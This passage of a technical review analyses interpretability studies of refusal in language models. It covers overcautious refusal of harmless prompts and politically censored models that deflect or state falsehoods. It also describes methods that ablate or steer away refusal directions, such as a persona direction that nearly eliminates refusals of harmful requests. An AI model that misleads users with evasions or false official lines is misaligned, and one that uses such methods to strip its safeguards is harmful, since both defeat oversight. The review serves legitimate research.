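To measure the core, they ranked Gemma's 16,384 features by Δ, the difference in firing rates, and kept the top 1,000 for each category. At each of the three layers they studied, between 878 and 893 features were on all 11 lists.

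This overlap may be inflated. An SAE of this kind has only about 90 active features at a token, so there may not be 1,000 features with a positive score in every category. Features that score zero would then fill the remaining places on the lists, and a program that breaks ties by feature number would put the same ones on every list. The categories also mostly share a pool of benign prompts, which makes their rankings more alike.

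Steering with much shorter lists gives better evidence. The researchers averaged the directions of the ten highest-ranked features for each category and added the result to the model's state. In Gemma, this raised refusal rates to 71–100% on prompts it should decline and 65–100% on benign ones, while random features had much weaker effects. The Llama results are less consistent with a single control. At the highest strength, the features for help with crimes made Llama refuse 98% of the benign prompts but only 59% of those it should decline.

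The core doesn't appear to be a group of apology features, since the recurring features that Joad and colleagues list have labels such as disinformation, forced omniscience and missing input. However, GPT-4 generated these labels from the prompts alone, so it could name a feature after a type of request but not after an apology the feature helps produce.

### Refusals that survive ablation

Joad and colleagues ablated a direction derived from safety refusals and tested each category on 47 prompts that Gemma had refused. Refusal rates fell to between 0% and 15% on the SORRY-Bench and WildGuardMix categories, but more refusals remained in the four non-safety categories. If there were a single control, removing it should have stopped every kind of refusal.

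| Category | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that treat the model as a person | 45% | 40% | 47% |
| Incomplete requests | 34% | 11% | 15% |
| Ambiguous requests | 45% | 49% | 28% |
| Tasks the model can't do | 45% | 38% | 28% |

Joad and colleagues summarise the remaining refusal rates as roughly 0.3 to 0.5 and infer that these refusals depend on additional components. The range fits Gemma best. Gemma refused all of these prompts before the ablation, so removing the safety direction also stopped more than half of its non-safety refusals. This suggests that safety and non-safety refusals share a sizeable component but also have separate ones. We can't calculate the same drop for Llama and Qwen because the researchers chose the prompts based on Gemma's behaviour.

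Some of the remaining replies may not be refusals. WildGuard, the classifier used for these counts, sometimes labels a request for more information as a refusal. In one of the researchers' examples, it did so when a model asked what kind of food the user's friend liked before recommending a restaurant. Asking for missing details is often the right response to an incomplete or ambiguous request, and there's no reason to expect ablating a safety direction to stop it.

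In another test, Joad and colleagues used a direction from a different sample of WildGuardMix prompts. Ablating it removed 96% of Gemma's refusals in the safety and policy categories but only 25% in the other four. In Qwen, the figures were 92% and 76%. Non-safety refusals therefore seem to be much more separate in some models than in others.

Adding the direction for one category, unqualified advice, at strength 60 made Gemma refuse every prompt in the test set, yet ablating it stopped none of the refusals. Ablating any one of the 11 category directions stopped at most about 14% of Gemma's refusals. In this model, the directions are sufficient to cause refusals but mostly not necessary for them.

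The choice of prompts matters as much as the category. Ablating a direction estimated from one sample of WildGuardMix prompts stopped 1.8% of Gemma's refusals, while ablating one from a differently selected sample stopped 75.8%. When an ablation fails to stop refusals, the cause may be how the direction was estimated, and the model may still use that kind of information.

Joad and colleagues also report that a direction from a mixture of all 11 categories stopped 81% of refusals in Gemma, 70% in Llama and 87% in Qwen, which they take as evidence of a common core. But in their detailed results, the plain mixture averaged only 46%, 38% and 35% over five random draws. The 81% and 70% figures match the best draws from a selection of short questions with clear-cut refusals, and the 87% figure matches the WildGuardMix sample. A single direction can stop many kinds of refusal, but finding one takes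 more careful selection than a reader would expect from the headline figures.

### Adding safety language to replies about the system prompt

Khindkar and Povarova tested a narrower change of wording in Gemma 2 9B. When asked for its system prompt, the model tends to talk about itself ("as a language model"), whereas it talks about danger and illegality when a request is harmful. They added the direction for harmful requests while the model responded to questions about itself, to see whether its replies would include safety language.

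At layer 20, they averaged the states for harmful prompts and for neutral questions, and took v as the direction of length one between the two averages. At the last token before the reply, they changed the state to

x′ = x + α·s·v

where s is the distance between the two averages. With α = 1, the state moves as far towards "harmful" as the gap between a typical neutral question and a typical harmful request. They then counted matches with a list of 22 safety-related patterns, such as "dangerous", "harmful" and "illegal".

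| α | Safety matches per 100 tokens, mean | Median of the ten prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.55 | 1.02 |
| 0.5 | 3.95 | 3.07 |
| 1.0 | 7.11 | 7.62 |
| 1.5 | 9.50 | 9.44 |
| 2.0 | 10.37 | 11.32 |

Random directions of the same size gave 1.13 to 2.16. The refusal rate stayed above 0.80 and the text stayed coherent. Each row used only ten prompts, but the effect doesn't depend on a few of them. At α = 2, every reply had at least 3.77 matches per 100 tokens, while half of the unsteered replies had none. One unsteered reply, at 13.6, accounts for much of the unsteered mean, so the medians reflect the change better.

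The word list includes "I cannot provide", which is more a refusal phrase than safety language, but that phrase probably doesn't explain the whole effect. The replies were about 50 tokens long, so the means amount to roughly one match per unsteered reply and five per steered reply. A single added "I cannot provide" would account for only one of the four extra matches. In the printed examples, the steered model also talks about harming others and illegal activities, although the user had only asked about its instructions or guidelines.

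The same intervention worked in Gemma 2 2B at layer 12, where the rate rose from 1.72 to 6.37 at α = 1 and fell at higher strengths. In later layers of both models, the added direction soon made the text incoherent.

The reverse experiment had a weaker effect. On harmful requests, Khindkar and Povarova added the direction for questions about the model and counted phrases like "as an AI". The rate rose from 0.21 to 2.75 per 100 tokens, compared with 0.22 for a random direction. This rise is about a third of the one in the main experiment (2.5 against 7.8), although they describe it as an order of magnitude smaller. The size of the gap is uncertain because the two word lists differ in length and content. In the 2B model, the reverse effect was close to zero.

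Khindkar and Povarova infer that the harmful-content direction carries both the category of the request and the vocabulary of the refusal, while the direction for questions about the model mostly carries the category. Gemma may instead have a strong tendency to use safety language whenever it detects a harmful request. Adding a second direction wouldn't make the request harmless, so the safety language would remain and leave less room for other wording.

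### Whether the decision really stays fixed

This result shows that wording is separable from the decision only if the decision stays the same while the wording changes. The refusal rate above 0.80 doesn't establish that, because Khindkar and Povarova counted deflections as refusals. Without steering, about a third of Gemma's replies to questions about itself were deflections. When asked for its safety guidelines, for example, the model described itself as "an open-weights AI assistant" and didn't mention the request. With the direction added, it replied, "I cannot fulfill your request." Steering changed the deflection into an open refusal, though the user gets no guidelines in either case.

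Adding this direction can also cause refusals, since Arditi and colleagues used essentially the same one to make models refuse harmless instructions. At α = 1 or more, the model may start to treat a question about its system prompt as dangerous and refuse it for that reason. The safety language would then reflect a new decision to refuse rather than a rewording of the original refusal.

A related experiment by Khindkar and Povarova supports this concern. They fixed 250 SAE features at the levels typical of harmful requests while Gemma answered ordinary questions. The model refused 8 of 50, including a question about learning Spanish, which it called "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor". Fixing features for questions about the model had a similar effect on 7 of 50, with replies such as "I can't personally learn". Fixing random features caused no refusals in 150 trials. So both sets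 of features can affect whether Gemma answers and how it words its replies.

They tested ordinary questions only with SAE features, not with the direction. A useful control would be to add the direction on harmless questions at the same strengths. If some strength changed the vocabulary of existing refusals but caused no new ones, the case that wording can be changed separately from refusal would be much stronger. The steered model could also be asked Zhao and colleagues' question about whether a request is harmful. If it answered that asking for a system prompt is harmful, its judgement of the request would have changed too.

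Ablation avoids part of this problem, because removing features is less likely to create a new reason to refuse. When Khindkar and Povarova ablated layer-20 features related to questions about the model, many refusals became deflections. A phrase-based classifier measured a drop in the refusal rate from 100% to 35%, but GPT-4o-mini labeled 90% of the replies as refusals or deflections, so most of the apparent drop came from a change in how the model declined to answer.

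This is the better evidence that researchers can change the form of a refusal while the model still withholds the answer, but it is based on only 20 prompts. Some of the deflections may also differ from the old refusals in more than wording, since a model that changes the subject is no longer openly declining.

### Training a model to decide before it writes

Developers can also train a model to separate the decision to refuse from the wording of the refusal. One method adds special tokens to the vocabulary and trains the model to write one of them before the visible text of each reply. The model writes either a "respond" token or one of several refusal tokens, each for a different reason. Developers can then change how readily the model refuses by adjusting how likely a refusal token has to be before the model uses it.

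*From Refusal Tokens to Refusal Control* (Alagharu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of Llama 3 8B with a refusal token for each of CoCoNot's five categories. The researchers appended the matching token to each training prompt. They then computed five directions, each the difference in mean activations at that token's position between one refusal category and benign prompts. When the model runs, a linear classifier labels the prompt harmful or benign. The system then finds the model's most likely refusal token and adds or subtracts the corresponding direction.

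On average across the test sets, refusals of benign prompts fell from 17.1% to 3.4%, and refusals of harmful prompts rose by 14.2 points. These gains show that the method is useful, but not that it works because it uses five separate directions. The classifier determines whether the method pushes towards refusal or away from it, so much of the benefit could come from the classifier. A single learned combination of the five directions raised refusals of harmful prompts almost as much (12.9 points), but lowered refusals of benign prompts only to 8.2%.

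Alagharu and colleagues also read each state at a different refusal token, so part of the difference between any two directions comes from the tokens themselves. The model is therefore poor evidence of how ordinary chat models represent types of refusal. It does show that a model can learn to select refusal, and a broad reason for it, before it generates any apology or explanation.

### Training without stock refusals

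In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split each refusal in the training examples into a stock statement ("Sorry, but I can't help with that request") and a reason, such as the harm the request could cause. They trained base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, varying only the form of the replies to the harmful requests. They used another model to judge the results, with partial or overly cautious replies to harmless prompts counted as failures to answer.

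The table shows the share of requests that Llama 3.1 8B answered. Each cell gives results for two test sets: AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct for harmful requests, or XSTest and OKTest for harmless requests that look risky.

| Form of the safety replies in training | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Stock statement, then the reason | 2% / 2% | 39% / 41% |
| Stock statement only | 3% / 2% | 48% / 44% |
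| Reason, with the statement at the end | 2% / 4% | 60% / 54% |
| Reason only | 2% / 6% | 71% / 60% |
| One of 15 varied statements, then the reason | 2% / 2% | 55% / 55% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then the reason | 2% / 4% | 44% / 46% |

A model can evidently learn to decline without learning to say that it is declining. The model trained only on reasons, when asked how to blow up a house, replies that doing so is "highly illegal and dangerous" and suggests professional help. The reply contains no apology and no "I can't", so a keyword list would probably miss it. This model answered slightly more of MaliciousInstruct's requests than the model with stock statements, but on four sets of jailbreak-style prompts the two answered about the same share on average (20% and 21%).

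Wording still affected decisions on the harmless prompts. The model refused many more of them when its training refusals added a stock statement to the reasons, even though the harmful training requests were the same. The effect was largest when the statement came first. Mistral 7B showed a similar pattern, and its XSTest answers rose from 49% to 75% when training used reasons alone.

The "Thank you for asking!" result is the most relevant to apology features. This opener contains no apology, refusal or mention of danger, yet the model trained with it answered only a few more harmless prompts than the one trained with stock refusals. So the apology itself isn't what makes the model overcautious. Kim and Kim attribute the effect to the fixed pattern, which the model learns to associate with risky-looking words. Writing an opener that always preceded a warning in training also makes the model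 likely to write a warning next. Similarly, Kazei found that forcing a reply to start with "As" turned some answers into refusals.

To test the association with particular words, they added the stock statement only to training replies where the request contained one chosen word, such as "shoot" or "drug". They then asked 50 harmless questions for each word. The share of "shoot" questions answered fell from 88% to 72% when the statement was added for "shoot", but stayed at 88–90% when it was added for another word. The result for "money" is less clear. The share answered fell from 60% to 36% when the statement was added for "money", but it also fell to 42% when the statement was added for any of the other words, a difference of only three questions out of 50 between the targeted effect and the general one.

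Examples in the prompt had a similar effect without any training. When Kim and Kim showed base Llama two safety examples with reasons alone, it answered 81% of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with 52% when the examples also had stock statements. The format of the examples can therefore change whether a model refuses. These experiments used base models and, in the fine-tuning case, only 256 safety examples, so the effects could be smaller in a chat model with far more varied safety training. They also didn't show which internal features changed.

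### Refusal and the model's persona

Refusals often present the model as a character, as in "As an AI assistant, I can't help with that". If refusals depend on that character, changing the persona should affect whether the model refuses as well as how it words the refusal. Zhong and Li (2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*. They instructed each model to be compliant or the opposite, and used the difference in mean activations between the two conditions as a direction for a compliant persona.

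They added this direction at layer 20 while the models answered 313 harmful requests. In some runs, they then removed the persona direction from the state at a single layer. The table gives the results for Llama.

| Intervention | Refusals | Replies counted as getting past the refusal | Broken text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Add the persona direction at layer 20 | 1.6% | 42.2% | 56.2% |
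| Also remove it at layer 18 | 1.9% | 46.0% | 52.1% |
| Also remove it at layer 20 | 96.8% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Also remove it at layer 22 | 85.9% | 10.2% | 3.8% |
| Also remove it at layer 24 | 49.8% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Also remove a random direction at layer 22 | 1.6% | 44.4% | 54.0% |

In Qwen, adding the persona direction lowered refusals from 69.0% to 31.9%. Zhong and Li conclude that the models compute a refusal in earlier layers and that persona controls whether later layers express it. They point out that the persona and refusal directions are far from opposite (their cosine similarity is −0.18 in Llama), so the persona direction doesn't simply cancel the refusal direction.

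Two of the results across layers are expected from the experiment's design, so they add little evidence. Removing the direction at layer 20 undoes an addition made at that layer, so refusals should return, while removing it at layer 18 can't undo an addition made two layers later. Layer 22 is a better test because layers 21 and 22 have already processed the changed state. Refusals still returned to 85.9%, which suggests that those two layers hadn't yet produced most of the lasting effect. By layer 24, removing the direction reversed less of the effect. These results show when the added vector takes effect, but they can't show where persona normally influences refusal, because the researchers chose where to add the vector.

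Adding the refusal direction back also worked better at later layers. At layers 22 and 24 together, it raised Llama's refusals to 65.5%. At layer 14 it raised them only to 2.6%, which Zhong and Li take as a sign that the persona blocks an existing refusal signal. Although 95.8% of those replies counted as getting past the refusal, a grader for harmful content scored them at almost zero. The refusal count came from a keyword search, so some of these replies may have been refusals or deflections in words the search didn't look for.

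More than half of Llama's replies were broken text when it was steered with the persona direction, so the steering did more than change the model's character. The direction was built using instructions that also told the model to comply, and questions that included requests for "just the facts" without warnings, so it could represent willingness to answer more than it represents a persona.

For the same reason, the study doesn't show whether refusals normally depend on the assistant persona. In Llama, the compliant direction had a similarity of only 0.10 to a separate direction for the model's default assistant character. Zhong and Li removed the compliant direction only after adding it, and didn't test how removing the default assistant direction affects ordinary refusals.

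## Deflection on politically sensitive and restricted topics

A model can avoid answering a question without refusing. For example, ablation turned some of Gemma's refusals to discuss itself into deflections. On political questions, a model may repeat a government's position as if it were the whole answer, give a summary too vague to be useful, or state something false. A reasoning model may also skip its reasoning and give a stock reply.

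Most of this research uses models from Chinese developers and topics that the Chinese government restricts, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Researchers can predict which questions the models will avoid and check the answers against the historical record. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) also screened a wider range of models with 32 questions about China and 32 matched questions about other countries. Of the 38 models with usable results, 29 treated the two sets about equally. Four censored the questions about China more often, by over 20 points. Three came from Chinese developers and the fourth was Amazon's Nova.

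### Why refusal counts miss it

Frank also had people label 128 Chinese-language replies from four models. A reply could get more than one label. Frank calls the "official line" label "propaganda".

| Model | Accurate | Official line | Evasion | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (Alibaba) | 3% | 94% | 12% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B (DeepSeek) | 0% | 78% | 41% | 0% |
| GLM-4-9B (Zhipu) | 88% | 0% | 3% | 12% |
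| Phi-4-mini (Microsoft) | 34% | 9% | 59% | 0% |

A refusal detector would rank GLM-4 as the most restrictive of the four models, although GLM-4 gave by far the most accurate answers. The number of replies overstates the sample size, because the set had only 16 Chinese prompts and the totals imply that half of the replies came from models with an unrelated direction ablated. That ablation didn't change how often the models gave the official line.

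Evasion is also harder to label than refusal. Two human raters agreed perfectly on which replies were refusals (κ = 1.0) but much less on which were evasive (κ = 0.40). An automated judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was less reliable. It marked 43 of a separate set of 96 replies as evasive, and the human rater agreed on only 14 of those 43. The judge often misclassified incomplete answers as politically slanted.

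The gap between refusing and avoiding may have widened in newer models. On the same 16 Chinese prompts, Qwen2.5-7B refused one, Qwen3-8B refused four, and two Qwen3.5 models refused none. Across these model generations, the average score for following the official line rose from 4.33 to 5.00, on a scale where 1 is neutral and 5 is the maximum. Frank calls this a suggestive trend. The Gemini judge assigned the scores. It also tagged two short scripted replies from Qwen3.5-9B as refusal-like, so the count of zero refusals depends on how refusal is defined.

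*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports a similar pattern in requests for help with political activity. When users wrote in Chinese, a substantial share of the replies referred them to official channels or gave heavily qualified help. Neither kind of reply contains an explicit refusal, so an audit that counts refusals would tend to miss both.

### Discovering forbidden topics

A fixed set of questions can only find restrictions that its designers thought of. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, built a crawler that gets the model to suggest the topics itself:

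1. The crawler asks about a sensitive topic and writes the first words of the model's reply or reasoning, such as a claim to remember the full list of forbidden topics. The model continues the list, and the crawler keeps the first ten terms.
2. It removes terms that mean the same as ones it already has.
3. For each new term, the model writes six requests and then tries to answer them. If it refuses at either step in at least half of the cases, the term counts as refused and can start a new round.

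The researchers first tested the crawler on Tulu-3-8B, whose developers published the 36 topics that its safety training covers. The crawler found 83% of them, compared with 77% for asking the model what it won't discuss. The difference was greater on DeepSeek-R1-70B, a version of Llama 3.3 70B further trained for reasoning, where asking missed the politically sensitive topics that the crawler found. The models they crawled were similar in their refusals on illegal activities but differed widely in their refusals on political topics.

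The third step counts only refusals, so if a model answers every request about a topic with an official statement, the crawler will list that topic as permitted.

Rager and colleagues also crawled a model that the company Perplexity had fine-tuned to remove DeepSeek's political censorship. At its normal numerical precision, the model answered questions on all ten political topic groups in which they had found refusals. A version compressed to 8 bits per weight refused all ten. In one example, it skipped its reasoning and wrote "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question." Rounding the weights is unlikely to have created new refusals on these particular topics, so the fine-tuning had probably suppressed the original refusals without removing them.

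### Reasoning that stops before it starts

Visible reasoning can help detect deflection. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compares DeepSeek's reasoning with its final answers to find content that the answers leave out. This comparison is only possible when the model writes out its reasoning, and DeepSeek models often write none on political topics. Rager and colleagues call this thought suppression.

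Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, measured deflection separately from refusal in three Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. They used 513 harmful prompts and 1,455 prompts on topics the Chinese government was likely to find objectionable.

| Model | Prompts | Refused | Skipped reasoning | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Harmful | 6.6% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
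| 1.5B | Political | 25.0% | 59.8% | 24.8% |
| 7B | Harmful | 23.0% | 5.1% | 4.3% |
| 7B | Political | 32.4% | 75.3% | 31.5% |
| 32B | Harmful | 25.7% | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| 32B | Political | 43.6% | 74.8% | 41.6% |

The models skipped their reasoning in at least 95% of political refusals but in fewer than 20% of refusals of harmful requests, so these models usually produce the two kinds of refusal in different ways. The table also shows that on 33–44% of the political prompts, the model skipped its reasoning and then replied without a refusal phrase, so a refusal count would miss these replies. In the examples Cyberey and Evans print, such replies tend to follow the Chinese government's position. The political refusal rates may be higher than they would be for ordinary political questions, because one of the two political prompt sets came from requests that earlier Qwen models had refused.

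These figures are correlations, and skipped reasoning is a poor sign of refusal. Rager and colleagues examined 300 replies from DeepSeek-R1-70B, half of them refusals. Skipped reasoning identified refusals with a recall of 0.96 and a precision of 0.60, which implies that the model also skipped its reasoning in about 64% of the replies that weren't refusals. Some of these were brief answers to harmless questions, and others were longer replies in line with official positions.

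To test for a causal effect, Rager and colleagues forced the model to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless requests. The model refused three, including a question about types of tea. Skipping alone therefore rarely causes a refusal on a harmless topic, though it might matter more on a sensitive one.

They also argue that forced skipping makes refusal more likely even when the model still answers. They subtract the score of "Okay" from the score of "Sorry" as the first word after the reasoning, then divide the difference with skipping by the difference without it. The average ratio was 3.43, and they interpret any value above 1 as a shift towards refusal. But that only follows if "Sorry" scores higher than "Okay" without skipping, and we'd expect it to score lower on harmless questions. If "Sorry" trails by 2 points without skipping and by 6 points with it, the ratio is 3 even though an apology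 has become less likely.

#### Steering refusal and skipped reasoning

Cyberey and Evans found a separate direction for each behaviour. For refusal, they scored each prompt by how likely the model's next few tokens were to form a refusal or a compliant reply. They then compared the average states, giving more weight to clearer cases. They combined ablation and steering by removing the state's component along the direction and adding λ times the component of a typical full refusal.

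The tests covered eight chat models from Chinese and Western developers. With λ = −1, the average probability of refusal on JailbreakBench's harmful requests fell from 0.94 to 0.02 in Gemma 2B and from 0.94 to 0.16 in Qwen 7B. With λ = 1, Gemma 2B refused essentially all of a set of ordinary instructions, while Llama 2 7B's average probability of refusal reached only 0.47. The method works similarly in models from both groups of developers, but the tests used harmful and harmless requests, so they don't measure political refusals.

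To find a direction for skipped reasoning, Cyberey and Evans used the line breaks that the 7B DeepSeek model writes after the marker that opens its reasoning. The model writes two if it's about to skip reasoning and one if it's about to reason. They weighted prompts by the difference between the probabilities of these two outputs and built the direction in the same way. Steering the model against this direction made the single line break more likely, and in the printed examples the model went on to discuss topics it had avoided.

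The example of Taiwan shows why the steered answer shouldn't be treated as the model's hidden opinion. The unsteered model stated the Chinese government's position. Moderate steering produced a reply that described the issue as complex, and stronger steering produced one that called Taiwan an independent nation. Taiwan's status is disputed, so the steering moved the reply from one political position to another rather than simply uncovering a fact.

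The examples also can't separate the effect of the direction from the effect of the reasoning, because Cyberey and Evans changed the state at every token of the reply. DeepSeek recommends starting the reply with the opening marker and a single line break to make the model reason. Running the same political questions that way, without steering, would show how much of the change comes from the reasoning alone.

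### Features found in only one model

If some models avoid a topic and others don't, the feature responsible might exist in only some of them. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) looked for such features by comparing models from different developers. They did the work at Anthropic but studied other companies' models.

A standard crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for two models, is poorly suited to this. A feature that helps to reconstruct both models reduces the total error more than one that helps with only one, so training favours shared features. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore divided the dictionary into three parts before training:

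Qwen state ≈ shared features + Qwen-only features

Llama state ≈ shared features + Llama-only features

The researchers reserved 5% of the roughly 131,000 features for each model. Qwen-only features have no direction in Llama, so errors in reconstructing Llama can't make them shared. The researchers trained the dictionary on 100 million pairs of internal states from the models' middle layers, after matching up stretches of text that the two models split into different tokens.

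This division makes a feature exclusive by design, but the feature could still represent something that both models have. On artificial data with known answers, the new method found more of the truly exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, but it usually raised more false alarms too. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore added a check that doesn't use the crosscoder. They fitted a linear map from one model's states to the other's, used it to translate a feature's direction, and steered both models. Claude Opus 4.1 then rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating. The main features below all scored the maximum of 5, although a poor map would also produce a high score.

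| Model | Feature, as the researchers label it | Effect of turning it up | Effect of turning it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Chinese Communist Party (CCP) alignment | Gives the official line | Gives a more factual answer |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | CCP alignment | Gives the official line | Stops avoiding the topic |
| Llama 3.1 8B | American exceptionalism | Asserts American superiority | No interpretable change |
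| GPT-OSS-20B | Copyright refusal | Refuses harmless requests on copyright grounds | Attempts text it would otherwise decline to provide |

The unsteered Qwen3-8B refused the example question about Tiananmen Square. When the CCP feature was turned up, the model began to answer with the official account, whereas it should have refused more firmly if the feature controlled refusal. The feature seems to control which position the model takes, and the ordinary refusal lies somewhere between the two steered answers.

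Across 30 prompts, steering this feature raised or lowered Qwen's alignment with official positions, depending on the direction of steering, but hardly affected Llama's. Steering also made Qwen write about the CCP unprompted when it was asked about other countries. Part of the effect may therefore come from making Qwen write about Chinese politics, a topic on which its training has already taught it what to say.

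The copyright feature behaves more like a refusal feature. When researchers turned it up, GPT-OSS-20B refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich because of copyright concerns. The reason for the refusal matched the feature they had added, as with the topic features for scams or sexual content in Gemma. When they turned it down, the model stopped refusing but mostly invented text instead of reproducing the protected work, and its writing became much less coherent. The researchers don't report the feature's effect on harmful requests, so it could be specific to copyright or could feed a more general refusal mechanism.

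Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most of the exclusive features they found don't correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. They picked out these few by searching the automatic labels for potentially concerning ones, then steering with those features. They expected the political features because of Rager and colleagues' work, but did not expect the copyright one. The CCP feature in Qwen appeared in every training run, and the American exceptionalism feature appeared in four of five.

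### Whether political avoidance uses the safety mechanism

Political questions could activate the same features as harmful requests, or they could have their own trigger that leads to the same refusal output. The model could also have learned avoidance as a separate response. For open refusals, the evidence best fits a separate trigger, perhaps with the same output as refusals of harmful requests. For answers that give the official line, it best fits a separate learned response.

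The case for a separate trigger starts with Frank's comparison of two difference-of-means directions, one between politically sensitive and control questions and the other, the usual one, between harmful and harmless requests. Their cosine similarity was at most about 0.06 in Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-R1-7B and Phi-4-mini, compared with 0.70 or more for the knowledge and safety refusals that Son and colleagues studied. In GLM-4, the similarity reached 0.93 in early layers with one set of political questions but only 0.16 with a broader set. These estimates also need plenty of data. For Yi-1.5-9B, Frank got 0.83 with eight pairs of harmful and harmless prompts but 0.06 with 120 pairs.

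This evidence is only correlational, and it is more about the topic of a request than about refusal, since the models answered many of the sensitive questions. Two unrelated triggers could also produce the same output.

Frank tested for a shared output by ablating each direction in Qwen3-8B.

| Reply | Political direction ablated | Safety direction ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0% | 35% |
| Evasion | 1% | 23% |
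| Wrong event or date | 59% | 6% |
| Filler or garbled text | 33% | 17% |
| Accurate or partly accurate | 1% | 13% |

Frank concludes that removing the safety direction removes political censorship in this model, but the model still refused or evaded the question in 58% of its replies. The safety direction may contribute to political refusals without being necessary for all of them.

The wrong answers in the other column included Pearl Harbor in place of Tiananmen Square. Frank infers that Qwen3-8B stores its knowledge of these events along the same direction as their sensitivity. But Frank subtracted 2 to 20 times the component along that direction, whereas ordinary ablation removes the component by subtracting it once. At a strength of 8, the component ends up reversed and seven times its original size. That disturbance could have caused the errors, although the same multiples for the safety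 direction produced no wrong events.

Results from the other three models are too small to be conclusive. Ablating the political direction raised accurate replies from 15 to 17 out of 32 and lowered evasive ones from 6 to 4.

#### One signal, refusal or evasion

A follow-up, *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026), varied the strength of the political direction in Qwen3-8B across 120 questions. Without steering, the model refused nine of them, eight of which were about Tiananmen Square. Subtracting more of the direction gradually reduced those eight refusals to none, while adding it made the model refuse other political topics too, each at a different strength. So this direction controls refusal in the same model where turning up the CCP feature replaced a refusal with the official line. Together, these results are probably the best evidence that refusing and giving the official line are separate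 responses, but they come from different studies.

As the signal weakened, some refusals seemed to become evasive replies and others factual ones. If that holds up, Qwen could be deflecting when the trigger is too weak to cause a refusal. Frank treats this result as exploratory because language models assigned the finer labels, and human raters checked only whether each reply was a refusal.

In the follow-up, Frank also looked for the attention heads that turn detection into refusal. In Qwen3-8B, the most likely starting point was a head at layer 17 that attends to the politically sensitive word. Disabling it weakened the contribution of five of the six later heads tested, but replacing its activity on a sensitive question with its activity on a matched control closed only about 1% of the gap between them. In Phi-4-mini, Frank tested full replies to harmful requests. Disabling the most likely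 starting head left 32 of 33 refusals in place, while disabling ten heads across several layers left eight. Running this test on both political and harmful requests in a single model would directly test whether the two share an output.

#### False answers and what the model knows

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied replies that avoid a topic by stating falsehoods. They chose 90 questions that Qwen3-32B often answered inaccurately, favouring those it sometimes answered correctly over those it always refused. They expected that removing the refusal direction would largely solve the latter, which implies they thought false answers depend less on that direction.

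Training on honesty examples unrelated to the censored topics made the models more accurate. For the smaller model tested, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the share of relevant facts revealed over ten replies per question rose from 26% to 73%. The training couldn't have supplied those facts, so the model must already have contained them. Filling the prompt with unrelated conversations also helped, as did leaving out the chat template. This suggests that the avoidance is a learned behavior tied to ordinary chat, but it doesn't show that avoidance is separate from safety refusal, which can also break down under similar changes.

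Casademunt and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the model's internal signals as it read statements under instructions to be either factual or false. The classifier then distinguished true replies from false ones on the censored topics. This is correlational evidence that the model represents the falsehood of what it writes, and it doesn't show that this representation causes the avoidance. They also searched an SAE for features that would reveal the withheld facts, but most of the features they found were tied to the particular words that activated them.
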